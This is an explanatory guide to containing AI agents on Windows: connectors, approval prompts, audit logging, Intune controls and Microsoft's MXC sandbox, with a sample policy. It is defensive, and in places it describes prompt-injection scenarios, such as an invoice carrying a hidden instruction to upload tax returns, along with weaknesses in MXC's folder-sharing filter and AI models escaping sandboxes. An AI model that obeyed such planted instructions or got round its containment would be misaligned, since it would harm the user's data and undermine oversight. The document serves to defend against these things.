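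### Connectors compared with clicking

The first connectors to reach Windows Insiders were for File Explorer and Windows Settings. They arrived in build 26220.7344 for people with Copilot+ PCs, according to Thurrott's *New Windows 11 Insider Build Brings File Explorer and Settings Connectors*. By March 2026, Origin counted 11 connectors supplied with Windows, including ones for launching apps, managing windows and troubleshooting.

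Microsoft lists 11 tools in the File Explorer connector, which covers the six known folders and the public folders. Five read-only tools list folders, search, show a file's details and read its contents in two ways. The other six can create a folder or text file, edit text, move or rename a file, and compress or extract a folder. Microsoft labels these six "destructive" because they change what is on the disk.

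The electrician's job suits these tools well. The agent could find the 40 invoices with one search, read each one, and then rename and move each with a single request, for a total of 81 requests. It could also put the amounts in a text file that a spreadsheet program can open. An agent that clicks would have to open each PDF, find the date on the screen and type a new name in File Explorer, and it could make a mistake if a window appeared in an unexpected place.

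The connector also limits what the agent can request. It has no tool for deleting files, whereas an agent clicking in File Explorer can select 40 invoices and press Delete. However, an agent could still use the connector's editing tool to replace a text file's contents. In the settings that Windows Latest showed, the user could allow a whole connector, refuse it or choose to be asked, but could not allow searching while refusing editing.

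Windows gets less information about what an agent intends when the agent clicks a button than when it uses a connector with specific tools. If an agent presses a button in an accounting program, Windows can check whether the program may open a file, but it cannot normally detect whether the button pays a bill or prints one. A connector with separate tools for paying and printing would show which action the agent had chosen before it happened. This depends on how the developer builds the connector, because one with a single tool that runs any command would offer no such advantage.

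The Settings connector can switch the user's desktop from light mode to dark mode, even though Microsoft says contained connectors, including those supplied with Windows, have no direct access to the user's settings. Windows must therefore have some approved way to pass the change to the user's session, but Microsoft does not explain it in its containment documentation.

Containment on the PC also cannot restrict a connector that runs on a company's remote server. The proxy can check and log requests to it, but what happens to the data afterwards depends on that company. Origin found that Windows allowed remote connectors by default, though administrators could block them.

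An agent does not have to use the registry. Origin notes that developers can still connect an agent directly to an MCP server, as they did before Windows had a registry. If an ordinary desktop app starts such a server in the electrician's session, the server normally runs with the electrician's rights, and the choices on the agent's page in Settings do not restrict it. Before relying on those choices, the electrician needs to check that the agent runs in a workspace and uses connectors from the registry.

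## Supervising the agent and keeping a record

The agent works on a desktop that the monitor does not normally show, so the electrician will not see it misread a date. To catch the error, they need to check the status Copilot displays during the job, or the files and logs afterwards.

### What the user sees during a job

The electrician starts by choosing "Take Action" in Copilot's message box, attaching the Downloads folder and describing the job. Microsoft says Copilot then takes a few moments to create a desktop. From then on, the electrician can check the agent's progress, review its actions and take over.

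Microsoft also planned to show agents on the taskbar. Windows Latest's *AI Agents are coming to Windows 11 taskbar* (2025) describes a design in which a working agent has an icon there, like a minimized app. Hovering over the icon opens a small window that shows what the agent is doing. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 brings AI agents integration to the Taskbar* adds that a yellow alert on the icon means the agent needs an answer, and a green checkmark means it has finished.

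Microsoft tested this with Researcher, an agent that writes reports in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. In December 2025, Microsoft offered some business users in the United States a hover window with live updates on Researcher's reasoning (*Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7522*, 2025). Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* dates the wider rollout to April 2026 and describes a programming interface that lets other companies' agents appear on the taskbar too. These sources don't show that Copilot Actions, which works on local files, has the same display.

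The green checkmark is also easy to misread. The agent's app presumably sends its own status to the taskbar, so the checkmark means the app has reported the job complete, not that Windows has checked the 40 invoices. The model writes the reasoning updates, so they can repeat its mistakes. If it reads 3 July as 7 March, its update will give the wrong date too.

### Pausing, taking over and stopping

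Microsoft pledged that users could pause, take over or disable Copilot Actions at any time, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows 11 Receives Agentic AI Updates*. Each option affects unfinished work differently.

Suppose the electrician notices a wrong date while the agent is on the seventeenth invoice. The agent has renamed and moved 16 invoices. It has renamed the seventeenth but not yet moved it out of Downloads, and has not touched the other 23. It has added 16 rows to the spreadsheet but has not saved them.

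Pausing should leave the agent's session and the open spreadsheet as they are. Microsoft has not specified whether the agent stops immediately or finishes its current step first, so the electrician should wait for the display to stop changing before editing any files the agent was working on.

The electrician can take over the agent's desktop, for example to correct the date and save the spreadsheet. The programs there still run under the agent account. If the electrician signs in to a website during the takeover, the browser in the agent's profile may stay signed in, and the agent could use that login later. Signing out before handing back control is safer.

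Closing the conversation or quitting Copilot should end the agent's session. The 16 unsaved rows will probably be lost, but the 17 renamed invoices will keep their new names. Microsoft has not described a way to undo the whole job. To resume, the electrician would have to tell the agent that 24 invoices are still in Downloads, that one of them already has its new name, and that the spreadsheet needs all 40 rows. With a staging copy, the electrician could delete the copied files and start again.

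If Copilot freezes, an administrator may be able to sign the agent account out from the Users page of Task Manager, the Windows tool for managing running programs. Disconnecting the PC from the internet should also stop an agent whose model runs in the cloud, because the agent can no longer get its next step, but a script it has already started could keep running. Neither measure can recall an email or file the agent has already sent.

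### Do people read approval prompts?

The model cannot skip the consent dialogs for known folders and connectors, because Windows blocks access until the user answers. Microsoft said that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive actions and important decisions. These requests are less dependable because Copilot must first recognize that an action is sensitive. It would probably ask before paying a bill, but it might not recognize that overwriting one invoice with another is sensitive.

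Even when a prompt appears, the user may approve it without reading it. The best figures come from coding agents. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

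But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That may suit a programmer who follows the agent's output in a terminal, but it is harder for an electrician who has hidden the agent while writing a quote.

Approving a whole plan avoids repeated prompts, but people can misjudge plans too. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The study compared how taking part in each stage affected people's trust and the results. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped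 carry it out where necessary, but people too readily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong.

There seem to be no published studies of how people respond to prompts in the Windows agent workspace. Programmers may judge a command better than most people judge a file operation, and volunteers in a simulation have no money or files to lose. Even so, the results give good reason to doubt that the electrician would carefully read 120 prompts for 40 invoices.

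Prompts may still be useful despite the 93% approval rate. Careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were reasonable. Users refused about one request in 14, and some of those refusals probably prevented damage. A prompt is most valuable before an irreversible action, such as a payment or an upload. If the electrician asked Copilot only to rename some files and it tries to send one to an unfamiliar website, even a hurried reader might notice.

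Prompts therefore work best when they are rare and specific. A system can keep them rare by letting the agent work freely within fixed limits and involving the user only when the agent reaches one. MXC supports this approach. Millward reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) that agents would be able to explain which task their permissions prevent, choose a safe alternative or, where supported, request action from the user or an administrator.

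The electrician can get a specific prompt without any new feature by asking the agent to list the 40 old and new names before it changes anything. Reading the whole list is worthwhile because, if two of the new names are wrong, checking five at random has only a 24% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 20 has a 76% chance. After the job, the electrician should also count the files. If there are 39 invoices instead of 40, the agent has probably saved one over another.

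### Microsoft's aims and the current builds

The audit log in Microsoft's principles is meant to be tamper-evident, so that any change to it leaves a trace. One way to build such a log is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry and store it in the next one. If someone later edits the twentieth entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the twenty-first.

Microsoft's support article does not explain how to find or check such a log. In November 2025, Microsoft said only that administrators would be able to observe agents with familiar tools for managing accounts and event logs. The documented features fall short of the aims in several places:

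| Microsoft's aim | What Microsoft has documented | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Users review the steps and approve the plan | Users can check progress and see the actions taken | A required plan review before work starts |
| Agents ask for a decision where necessary | Windows asks about known folders and connectors, and Copilot may ask about sensitive actions | A list of actions that always need approval |
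| Agents log their activities | Copilot shows the actions taken | How long the list lasts and whether users can export it |
| Windows verifies activities with a tamper-evident log | Administrators can use ordinary event log tools | The tamper-evident log itself |
| People can tell an agent's actions from a user's | Each agent has its own account | A way to separate the user's clicks during a takeover |

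An agent with a standard account cannot normally clear the ordinary Windows Security log. An administrator can, although Windows then records who cleared it. On a home PC the electrician is usually the administrator, so the log can help the electrician find out what happened but would be weak evidence in a dispute with a customer.

### What the event log would show

Windows attaches an account name to the events in its Security log, so an administrator can tell the agent's actions from the electrician's, and one agent's from another's. The administrator can read the log by opening Event Viewer and choosing Windows Logs, then Security.

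By default, however, the log would contain little about the invoices. Windows normally records sign-ins but does not record each program that starts or each file that a program opens. Microsoft has not published a list of events specific to the agent workspace. If Windows treats agent accounts like other accounts, the job should leave these standard events:

| What happens | Event number | Recorded by default? |
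|---|---|---|
| The agent account signs in | 4624 | Yes |
| The agent starts a program | 4688 | No |
| The agent reads, changes, renames or moves an invoice | 4663 | No |
| The agent deletes an invoice | 4663 and 4660 | No |
| The agent's session ends | 4634 | Yes |

To record file activity, the electrician has to turn on auditing before the job. This takes two steps. The first is to run this command as an administrator:

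```
auditpol /set /subcategory:"File System" /success:enable
```

The second is to open the Properties of Downloads, choose Security, Advanced and then Auditing, and add an entry for the accounts and actions to record. The electrician then does the same for Documents. Choosing "Everyone" is practical because the agent's account may change between jobs, and it records the electrician's own actions for comparison. When the agent renames an invoice, the main details in the log might look like this:

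```
Event ID:      4663
Account Name:  CopilotAgent
Object Name:   C:\Users\Electrician\Downloads\scan0017.pdf
Process Name:  C:\Windows\explorer.exe
Accesses:      DELETE
```

This entry shows that the agent account acted on the file, and the log records when. Windows uses the "DELETE" permission for renaming and moving a file as well as for deleting it, but an actual deletion also produces event 4660. The entry does not give the invoice's new name, so the electrician would have to work that out from the files or from Copilot's list of actions.

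Forty reads, forty renames and forty moves would produce at least 120 file events, and probably many more, because programs often open a file several times for one task. When the Security log reaches its limit, normally 20 MB, Windows overwrites the oldest entries. Anyone auditing busy folders should make the log larger or save a copy soon after the job.

**Logs can attribute a deletion to the wrong party.** If the electrician takes over the agent's desktop and deletes an invoice, the log will probably record the deletion under the agent's account, because the program runs under that account. Synced folders cause the opposite problem. If the agent deletes an invoice and OneDrive then removes the electrician's copy from a laptop, the laptop's log records the deletion under the electrician's account. In that case, the log to check would be the one on the PC where the agent ran.

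**Actions inside apps and websites.** If the agent uploaded a tax return, file auditing could show that a browser running under the agent's account had opened the file, but not whether the browser had sent it or where. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would soon build the functions of its detailed monitoring tool, Sysmon, into Windows. Sysmon can record which program and account made a network connection, but not the contents of an encrypted upload.

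Connectors can leave a more readable record, such as a request to move a named invoice to a named folder. Microsoft says connectors in the Windows registry have their own identity and audit trail by default.

If the agent saves one invoice over another, the log can show which account changed the file but not why. The entry would be the same whether the agent misread a date, acted on an ambiguous request or followed an instruction planted in an invoice. To tell these apart, the electrician needs the Copilot conversation and the original invoices, so it is best to keep both until someone has checked the results. Asking the agent why it acted may provide a clue, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the mistake.

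### Controls for organizations

An organization with hundreds of PCs cannot rely on each employee to watch an agent and read a log. It also has to find agents that employees installed without asking. Microsoft has built most of its tools for this into its paid management and security products, so they are of little use to someone using a PC at home.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced a public preview of policies that let administrators turn agent workspaces and connectors on or off, control access to the connector registry, and set stricter or looser security rules for different groups. Administrators can apply them through Intune or Group Policy, the long-standing Windows system for managing settings centrally. An office could keep the workspace off on its reception PC, turn it on for one volunteer, and let its developers test connectors under looser rules.

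Intune's new agent containment policy limits what an MXC agent can do. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (November 2026) explains how an administrator opens Agent containment under Endpoint security, sets folder and network access, and chooses which agents the policy covers. Each folder can be blocked, read-only, or open for reading and writing. When an agent asks Windows for a container, Windows checks the request against the policy. If the request exceeds the policy's limits, Windows refuses it and returns enough information for the agent to adjust.

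A company could use this to let an agent edit a project while keeping it out of a folder of passwords. The first version of the policy covers only process containers, MXC's form of process isolation. The first two supported agents are GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI Codex CLI, which programmers run from a command line. Microsoft also promised Intune rules for session isolation in June, but the first version does not include them.

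**Finding and blocking agents.** Agent 365 is Microsoft's service for listing and managing an organization's agents. Microsoft made it generally available on 1 May and introduced a preview that finds agents on employees' PCs with help from Intune and Defender, its security software (Microsoft, 2026). In June, Microsoft said this discovery would start with OpenClaw, an agent people can run on their own computers. Nair (2026) reported in *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* that the number of agents covered had grown by 24 November.

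Once an administrator identifies an unwanted agent, Intune can mark any PC that has the agent's app as breaking company rules. Conditional Access, the part of Entra that controls access to company data, can then block that PC. The block applies to the whole device even when the agent is not running, so if one of six receptionists installs a banned agent on their shared PC, all six could lose access until someone removes the agent.

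The measure also leaves out many coding agents because administrators can block only apps with certain Windows installation identifiers. In the preview, they cannot select agents that come as editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm, a service that programmers use to install software.

In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026), who works with Intune, likes the approach because companies already use it to block PCs with outdated software. But Burgerhout notes that Microsoft's summary of its November announcements did not explain how discovery works or what counts as an agent. Microsoft's Intune guide provides part of the explanation by listing the products that supply the data, but it too covers only "supported" agents. An empty list in Agent 365 therefore does not prove that a company's PCs have no agents.

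Defender can also monitor some agents while they run and either record or block suspicious activity. According to Burgerhout, the products it covers include Claude Code, Claude Desktop and GitHub Copilot CLI.

**Agent identities.** A local agent account identifies an agent on one PC, while an identity in Microsoft Entra can also identify it across a company's services. An administrator could then block a misbehaving agent without blocking the employee who started it. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) described agent access rules that depend on risk and the condition of the device, and that can limit an agent to some of its user's permissions.

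Progress has been faster for cloud agents than for those on PCs. Microsoft's *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (2026) announced that agents built on services from companies such as Google, Salesforce and Anthropic would automatically receive an Entra Agent ID, with the rollout due to finish in December. It also announced identity and risk controls for local agents, but in late November Microsoft still described Entra attribution for agents in the user's own session as upcoming. For session isolation, Microsoft had said that an agent could have either a local identity or one backed by Entra, and that Windows would attribute all activity in the container to that identity.

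The table gives the status of each control in December 2026.

| Control | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for workspaces and connectors | Public preview since November 2025 | Microsoft has said little about them since |
| Intune limits for MXC process containers | Preview, rolling out | Two agents at first |
| Intune limits for MXC session isolation | Announced | Not in the first version of the policy |
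| Blocking PCs that have unwanted agents | Public preview | Misses extensions, npm packages and standalone programs |
| Agent 365 | Available | Finding agents on PCs is a separate feature |
| Agent 365 discovery of local agents | Preview | Supported agents only |
| Defender protection for running agents | Available | Requires Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 |
| Entra Agent ID for connected cloud services | Preview, rolling out | Features vary by service |
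| Entra attribution for agents in the user's session | Announced | No release date |

Some of these labels are imprecise. Microsoft described the MXC policies as "rolling out", while Burgerhout listed the controls for process containers as a preview. Burgerhout also found that a learning mode was already generally available. It lets administrators observe what an agent does before they enforce limits. This is a sensible place to start because a strict policy could break a tool that employees depend on.

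## Starting an isolated agent from a program

The electrician can use Settings to refuse an agent access to folders, and a company can set limits with Intune. A developer can set limits earlier, in the program that starts the agent. On Windows, the main tool for this is MXC, which contains no AI model. The developer's program gives MXC a command and a policy, and MXC runs the command in a container, an environment restricted to what the policy allows.

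### What the developer declares

An MXC policy lists the folders that the command may read and those it may also change. Its network rules control outgoing connections, and its interface rules control the clipboard, the display and the use of windows.

MXC checks the request, turns the policy into restrictions that the operating system enforces, and starts the command. When the command ends, MXC returns its text output, any error messages and an exit code, which is normally zero if the program reports no error.

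*Microsoft Execution Containers* stresses that the contained program cannot control the policy, so code that a model writes cannot grant itself more access. If a malicious instruction planted in text the model reads leads it to write a script that opens the user's tax returns, Windows still blocks the script unless the developer allowed access to the folder containing them.

The developer also decides whether to contain the whole agent or only part of it, such as a plugin or code that the model has just written. Microsoft describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. The agent can still use the developer's tools and windows, but whatever runs outside the container keeps all of the user's rights. Two agents that use MXC can therefore have very different amounts of protection.

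MXC is open source. *MXC Internals*, Holmwood's (2026) study for Origin, examined the preview's code and found ten types of container, one unfinished, for Windows, Linux and macOS. All ten take the same kind of policy, but some enforce it better than others. Some network rules, for example, worked only if the contained program cooperated by sending its traffic through a proxy, a program that relays connections.

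The day before it released version 1.0, Microsoft removed its warning not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. The release has software kits for Rust, .NET and Node.js. Developers who don't want to build a kit into their app can write the same request in a file and pass it to a separate program, `wxc-exec.exe`.

### A policy for the invoice job

Suppose a software company sells the electrician an invoice app with an agent built in. The app sends the text of the 40 invoices to a model in the cloud. The model writes a script that renames the files and fills in the spreadsheet, and the app runs this script on the PC. Since the model writes a new script for each job, the company cannot test it in advance, so the app runs it through MXC:

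```
import * as mxc from '@microsoft/mxc-sdk/v1';

const support = mxc.getPlatformSupport();
if (!support.isSupported) {
  throw new Error('This PC cannot contain the invoice script');
}

const result = await mxc.run({
  command: 'node C:\\Users\\Electrician\\InvoiceScript\\sort.js',
  filesystem: {
    readonlyPaths: ['C:\\Users\\Electrician\\InvoiceScript'],
    readwritePaths: ['C:\\Users\\Electrician\\InvoiceStaging']
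  },
  network: { egress: { default: 'deny' } },
  timeoutMs: 600_000
});

if (result.exitCode !== 0) {
  throw new Error(result.stderr);
}
```

The structure follows an example for version 1.0 in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). The name `readwritePaths` comes from Microsoft's preview documentation, so a developer should check it against the current reference.

| Part of the code | What it does |
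|---|---|
| `import` | Loads version 1 of the Node.js kit under the name `mxc` |
| `getPlatformSupport` | Stops the job if the PC cannot run MXC, so that the app never runs the script without limits |
| `command` | Starts Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, and gives it the model's script |
| `readonlyPaths` | Allows reading, but not changing, the folder that holds the script |
| `readwritePaths` | Allows reading and changing everything in the staging folder |
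| `network` | Blocks outgoing connections ("egress") |
| `timeoutMs` | Ends the job after 600,000 milliseconds, or ten minutes |
| `exitCode` | Treats any exit code except zero as a failure and reports the error text |

The code does not name a container, so MXC uses process isolation, the default on Windows. The staging folder holds copies of the 40 invoices and the spreadsheet. The script can change those 41 files but has no permission to access the other files in Documents.

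If one invoice contained a hidden instruction to upload the electrician's tax returns and the model obeyed it, the script would be unable to open the returns or connect to the attacker's website. But it could delete the copied invoices or put false amounts in the spreadsheet, because the job requires permission to change those files. The script could exit with code zero even if an amount were false, so the electrician still has to check the results.

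The policy also does not restrict the app, which runs outside the container and sends the invoice text to the cloud model. If the company moved the whole agent into the container, it would have to allow a connection to the model's server. The agent could then send anything it can read to that server.

CodeReport Global points out that MXC cannot control what a **signed-in account** may do on a remote service. If the policy let the script reach the electrician's online accounting service and the script had the password, MXC could not allow it to read invoices but block it from deleting them. The accounting service would have to enforce that rule. CodeReport Global advises developers not to pass such credentials to generated code.

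**Denied folders** let a developer block access to part of a folder that the policy allows. For example, the invoice app could have access to Documents but not to its Tax subfolder. Windows did not support this in the June preview, but process containers enforced it by October, according to Microsoft's documentation. A dedicated staging folder is still safer, because the app would have access to a medical letter that the electrician later saved elsewhere in Documents.

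**The interface rules** are missing from the example because the preview's defaults already blocked windows and the clipboard. These defaults can keep some programs from running even if they seem to have no interface. According to the documentation for Crabbox, a tool that can run commands through MXC, Windows PowerShell needs parts of the Windows graphics system and will not work unless the developer allows interface access. If the model wrote its script for PowerShell instead of Node.js, the company would have to loosen the policy.

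Developers often don't know every folder a program uses. MXC's audit mode records what a program tries to open and can produce a policy from the results. It turns the sandbox off while it records, so Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) advises using it only with code the developer controls. The invoice company could run it on a script that its own programmers had written and tested with sample invoices, but not on one the model had just written.

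### How process isolation restricts a program

Process isolation relies on an app container, a Windows mechanism that gives a program less access than the person who started it. The program runs in that person's session and under their account, but Windows gives it a second identity and checks both. If the program tries to open the person's tax returns, the attempt fails because the container's identity doesn't have access to them, even though the person's account does.

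This second check also protects some files that a separate account would not. An ordinary agent account could open the C:\Tax folder from the earlier example, but a program in an app container normally could not, because the folder's access control list has no entry for app containers.

Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* documents the Windows function behind process isolation, which was still experimental in June 2026. An app container starts without access to the network or most of the system. Permission for a folder extends to all its subfolders, but permission to change a whole drive, such as C:\, covers only the top level. Without that exception, one careless line in a policy could allow changes to almost everything on the drive.

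The program still shares a desktop with the electrician, so Windows puts it in a job, which is a group of processes that Windows can restrict together. The restrictions can stop the program from reading or changing the clipboard, and from interfering with windows that belong to programs outside the job. For a script with no interface, Windows can also block all calls to the part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics.

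Holmwood found that the preview created a program in a suspended state, applied these restrictions and only then let it run. The script therefore had no chance to copy a password from the clipboard before they took effect. Programs in an app container also cannot call the function, so generated code cannot use it to start another program under a looser policy.

Developers who call the function directly must name each container, and containers with the same name share permissions. If the invoice app used one name for both the invoice job and a job that reads the customer list, the invoice script might be able to open the customer list too.

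The method for controlling file access depends on the version of Windows. On PCs that lacked the new function, the standard preview build edited the access control lists of the user's real files and folders, then removed its entries when the job ended. If MXC crashed first, it removed them the next time it started. A user who opens a folder's Security tab during such a job may find an identifier beginning with S-1-15-2, which belongs to an app container, not an unknown person.

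### How session isolation works

Process isolation takes access away from a program that runs as the user. Session isolation starts the program as somebody else, under an account that has none of the user's personal files, and then adds the folders it needs. From the source code, Holmwood traced the calls that MXC made to Windows in June:

1. `RegisterApp` registers the program that wants to use isolated sessions. Registering it again does no harm.
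2. `AddUserAsync` creates a new agent account. Windows chooses the account's name, and MXC uses a separate ID to refer to it.
3. `ShareFolderBatchAsync` gives the account access to the folders in the policy.
4. `StartSessionAsync` opens a session for the account.
5. `RunProcessWithOptionsAsync` starts a program in that session. MXC passes text between this program and the one that requested it, and waits for it to finish.
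6. `StopSessionAsync` closes the session.
7. `RemoveUserAsync` removes the account.

MXC leaves the registration in place at the end, because the same app may have other sessions open that depend on it.

Developers do not normally make the seven calls themselves, because MXC wraps them in five steps, from provision to deprovision. For the electrician's job, the invoice app would request an account, share the staging folder, open a session and run the script. If the script stopped at the thirtieth invoice because of an unusual date, the app could get a corrected script from the model and run it in the same session. It would remove the account only after the job was done.

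Windows set how much power the new account had, and Holmwood could not determine the level because the component responsible was not part of the public code. The preview's code for starting a program in a session also did not apply all the restrictions that process isolation does. It set only the program's input and output, working folder, time limit and environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. A developer who moves the invoice script from process isolation to session isolation should therefore test whether the ban on network connections still works.

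Session isolation gives the agent its own session, so it does not rely on a list of blocked actions to keep the agent out of the electrician's windows. For agents with an identity in Microsoft Entra, the preview could pass Windows a short-lived sign-in token, and MXC did not store that token.

Microsoft limited the first release to non-interactive sessions, which have no visible desktop, and as of December 2026 it does not appear to have announced an interactive version. The invoice script can run in these sessions because it works directly on files, but an agent that opens the spreadsheet program and types in the amounts cannot.

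The agent workspace does have a desktop, but its future is uncertain, so building a new product on it is risky. Organizations can instead use Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft made generally available by June 2026. It runs the agent on a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centres that is separate from the user's machine. That is more than the electrician needs for 40 invoices, and using it would mean sending the files off the PC.

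### Shared folders and the temporary filter

The third step, sharing folders, had a serious weakness in the June preview. When a program shared a folder with an agent account, Windows applied the same permission to every file and subfolder inside it. This is useful for the staging folder, where the agent needs every invoice, but much less useful for a drive or a system folder.

If a developer shared C:\Program Files so that the agent could find one app, and the agent could change files there, it could replace a program that the user later opened. The replacement would run with the user's rights. Sharing a whole drive could expose far more. A comment in Microsoft's code described the effect on top-level folders as "catastrophic".

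Holmwood reported that Microsoft had responded with an "emergency mitigation", a filter that removed certain folders from a request before it reached Windows. The filter covered all 26 drive letters, the Windows folder, the folder that contains user profiles, and the main folders for programs and their shared data. In a comment, Microsoft acknowledged that the filter was incomplete and that a program could deliberately get around it. Microsoft added that the proper fix belonged in Windows and that programmers should delete the filter once that fix arrived.

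It is unclear whether version 1.0 replaced the filter. A developer can check the public code for the filter, but its absence would not show which versions of Windows have the fix. The safe approach is to share only a folder made for the job, which would limit the damage with or without the filter.

The filter also dropped folders without reporting an error. If a developer tried to share C:\, the agent would fail only later, when it could not open a file. It would be better to find out which file the agent needs and copy it into the shared folder than to share more folders until the error disappears.

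The weakness did not affect process isolation in the same way, because its documented function has the exception for whole drives. Access to an ordinary folder such as Documents still includes every subfolder with either method.

### Choosing a container

Process isolation and session isolation share the PC's kernel with the user's programs. MXC can also use three kinds of container that run on a virtual machine and so have their own kernel. Windows Sandbox is a temporary copy of Windows. Linux containers run Linux programs on Windows through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). Micro virtual machines (micro-VMs) contain just enough of an operating system to run one program.

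| Container | What it separates | Cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | One program and its children, within the user's account and session | Lowest; some programs need a looser policy | Released; Windows 11 24H2 or later |
| Session isolation | Account, files, clipboard, screen and input | A second session and its background programs | Part of MXC, but possibly limited to Insider builds; no visible desktop announced |
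| Windows Sandbox | A complete second Windows with its own kernel | Highest memory use and a slower start; not in Windows Home | Part of MXC; experimental until at least August |
| Linux containers | Linux programs inside a virtual machine | Cannot run Windows apps | In preview in June, with release planned for autumn |
| Micro-VMs | One program with a small kernel of its own | About 100 MB of memory; runs only certain kinds of program | Experimental |

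Some of these labels are tentative. In August, Microsoft still listed session isolation, Windows Sandbox, Linux containers and micro-VMs as experimental, and session isolation required Insider build 26300.8553. Spcnet.it's list from late October marks only micro-VMs as experimental. This suggests that the other three had progressed, but session isolation may still not work on every Windows 11 PC. The entry for Linux containers comes from Microsoft's *WSL container API developer reference*, which advised developers to wait for the general release before using them in finished products.

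Process isolation is the best choice for the electrician's invoices because the script runs for a few minutes, needs no desktop, and only has to open two folders. Session isolation would make more sense for an agent that worked all day with dozens of programs in the background, if the PC had a suitable version of Windows.

**Windows Sandbox**, as MXC set it up in the June preview, used a firewall to block every connection except those to the host PC. MXC reused the same virtual machine for several commands, so a file left by one script could affect the next. The way MXC closed the sandbox applied to the whole PC, so it could probably also have closed one that the user had opened for something else. A developer who needs a clean start should check whether version 1.0 still behaves this way.

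**Linux containers** suit agents that depend on Linux tools, as many coding agents do. MXC makes a Windows folder available under a Linux path, so C:\Invoices becomes /mnt/c/Invoices, and it can mark the folder read-only. A script that works directly on PDFs and spreadsheet files could run in the container, but the Windows version of the electrician's spreadsheet program could not.

**Micro-VMs** are designed to combine the speed of process isolation with a separate kernel. Microsoft recommends them for sensitive data and untrusted code from outside, and cites research showing that AI models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. MXC has two types, NanVix and Hyperlight. According to Microsoft's documentation, NanVix starts in about 100 milliseconds. If the invoice app started a separate micro-VM for each of the 40 invoices, one after another, the start-up time would total about four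 seconds. Running all 40 at once would use about 4 GB of memory.

NanVix handles files much like the electrician's staging copy. It copies the permitted folders into a temporary area, where the program works, and copies the changed files back when the program ends. Holmwood found that it copied nothing back if the program crashed or ran out of time, so a job that stopped halfway would leave the originals unchanged. But it did copy files back after an ordinary error, so a script that reported a problem with the thirtieth invoice could still replace the originals of the first 29.

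Hyperlight returns to a saved starting state before each run, so nothing in its memory carries over from one script to the next. Changes to a shared folder, such as an overwritten invoice, do remain, because Hyperlight gives the script direct access to that folder.

An app should stop if the container its developer chose is unavailable. Silently switching to a weaker one could leave the electrician with less protection than the company promised. Running the script with no container would be worse, so the invoice app checks for MXC first.

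### Agents that use MXC

The early adopters are mostly tools for programmers. GitHub Copilot CLI uses process isolation to restrict the code it generates and runs. GitHub made this local sandboxing generally available on the day Microsoft released MXC 1.0. GitHub's documentation describes the feature as a lighter form of isolation that limits processes and files without a virtual machine.

OpenClaw's gateway, which coordinates the agent, and its node, which acts on the PC, also run in MXC on Windows. Microsoft announced this in June, along with an app for setting OpenClaw up, but did not say which container they use. The choice matters because OpenClaw can run continuously, and session isolation would separate it from the user's desktop more fully than process isolation would.

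OpenAI's Codex took longer to adopt MXC, at least publicly. In June, an OpenAI engineer described the work with Microsoft as a way to "explore new patterns" for running generated code. By late October, Spcnet.it listed Codex among the tools that supported MXC. Codex already had its own sandbox, built on the security features of macOS and Linux, so MXC is only one of the ways it can restrict commands.

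Spcnet.it also lists Replit as a supported tool, along with LM Studio and Unsloth AI, two programs for working with AI models on a PC. Claude Code, Box, Manus and Perplexity were due to follow. NVIDIA has built the Windows version of OpenShell, its package for running always-on agents, on top of MXC, so developers who use OpenShell can get MXC's restrictions without writing the code for them.

The electrician cannot tell from such a list what a particular agent may do on the PC. Before buying the invoice app, the electrician could ask the company which parts of the agent run in a container, which folders the policy allows, and whether the contained code can use the internet. In the example above, the generated script runs in a container, the policy allows it to use two folders, and it cannot use the internet.

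## Giving an agent a separate workspace on macOS, Linux and ChromeOS

Macs, Linux PCs and Chromebooks have no single setting that gives an agent its own account and desktop. Apple limits agents through app permissions. The main Linux distributions have tools for separating accounts, files and screens, but do not appear to combine them into a workspace for agents. Google provides a separate virtual display in Android, but its instructions for users cover only phones. Computer users usually have to assemble the workspace themselves, which takes more work for an agent that clicks than for a script that needs no desktop.

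### Permissions for agents on a Mac

macOS asks for the user's consent before an app opens certain folders, a rule that Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* dates to version 10.15. Documents, Downloads and Desktop have separate permissions, so the electrician can allow the first two and refuse the third. The Windows consent dialog cannot do that.

An agent that clicks in other apps also needs Screen Recording permission to see their windows and Accessibility permission to operate their controls. OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps*, the instructions for one such agent, tells users to grant both in the Mac's settings because the agent cannot grant them to itself. Apple's *Mac User Guide* warns that an app with access to the Mac can also access contacts, calendars and other information.

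Apple began tightening these permissions in 2026, partly because of agents. In October, *Apple will start limiting Mac disk access for developers* (Hale, 2026) reported the plan to restrict Full Disk Access, which gives an app access to nearly all the user's protected data. The changes appeared in beta versions of macOS 27.3, which was still unreleased in early December.

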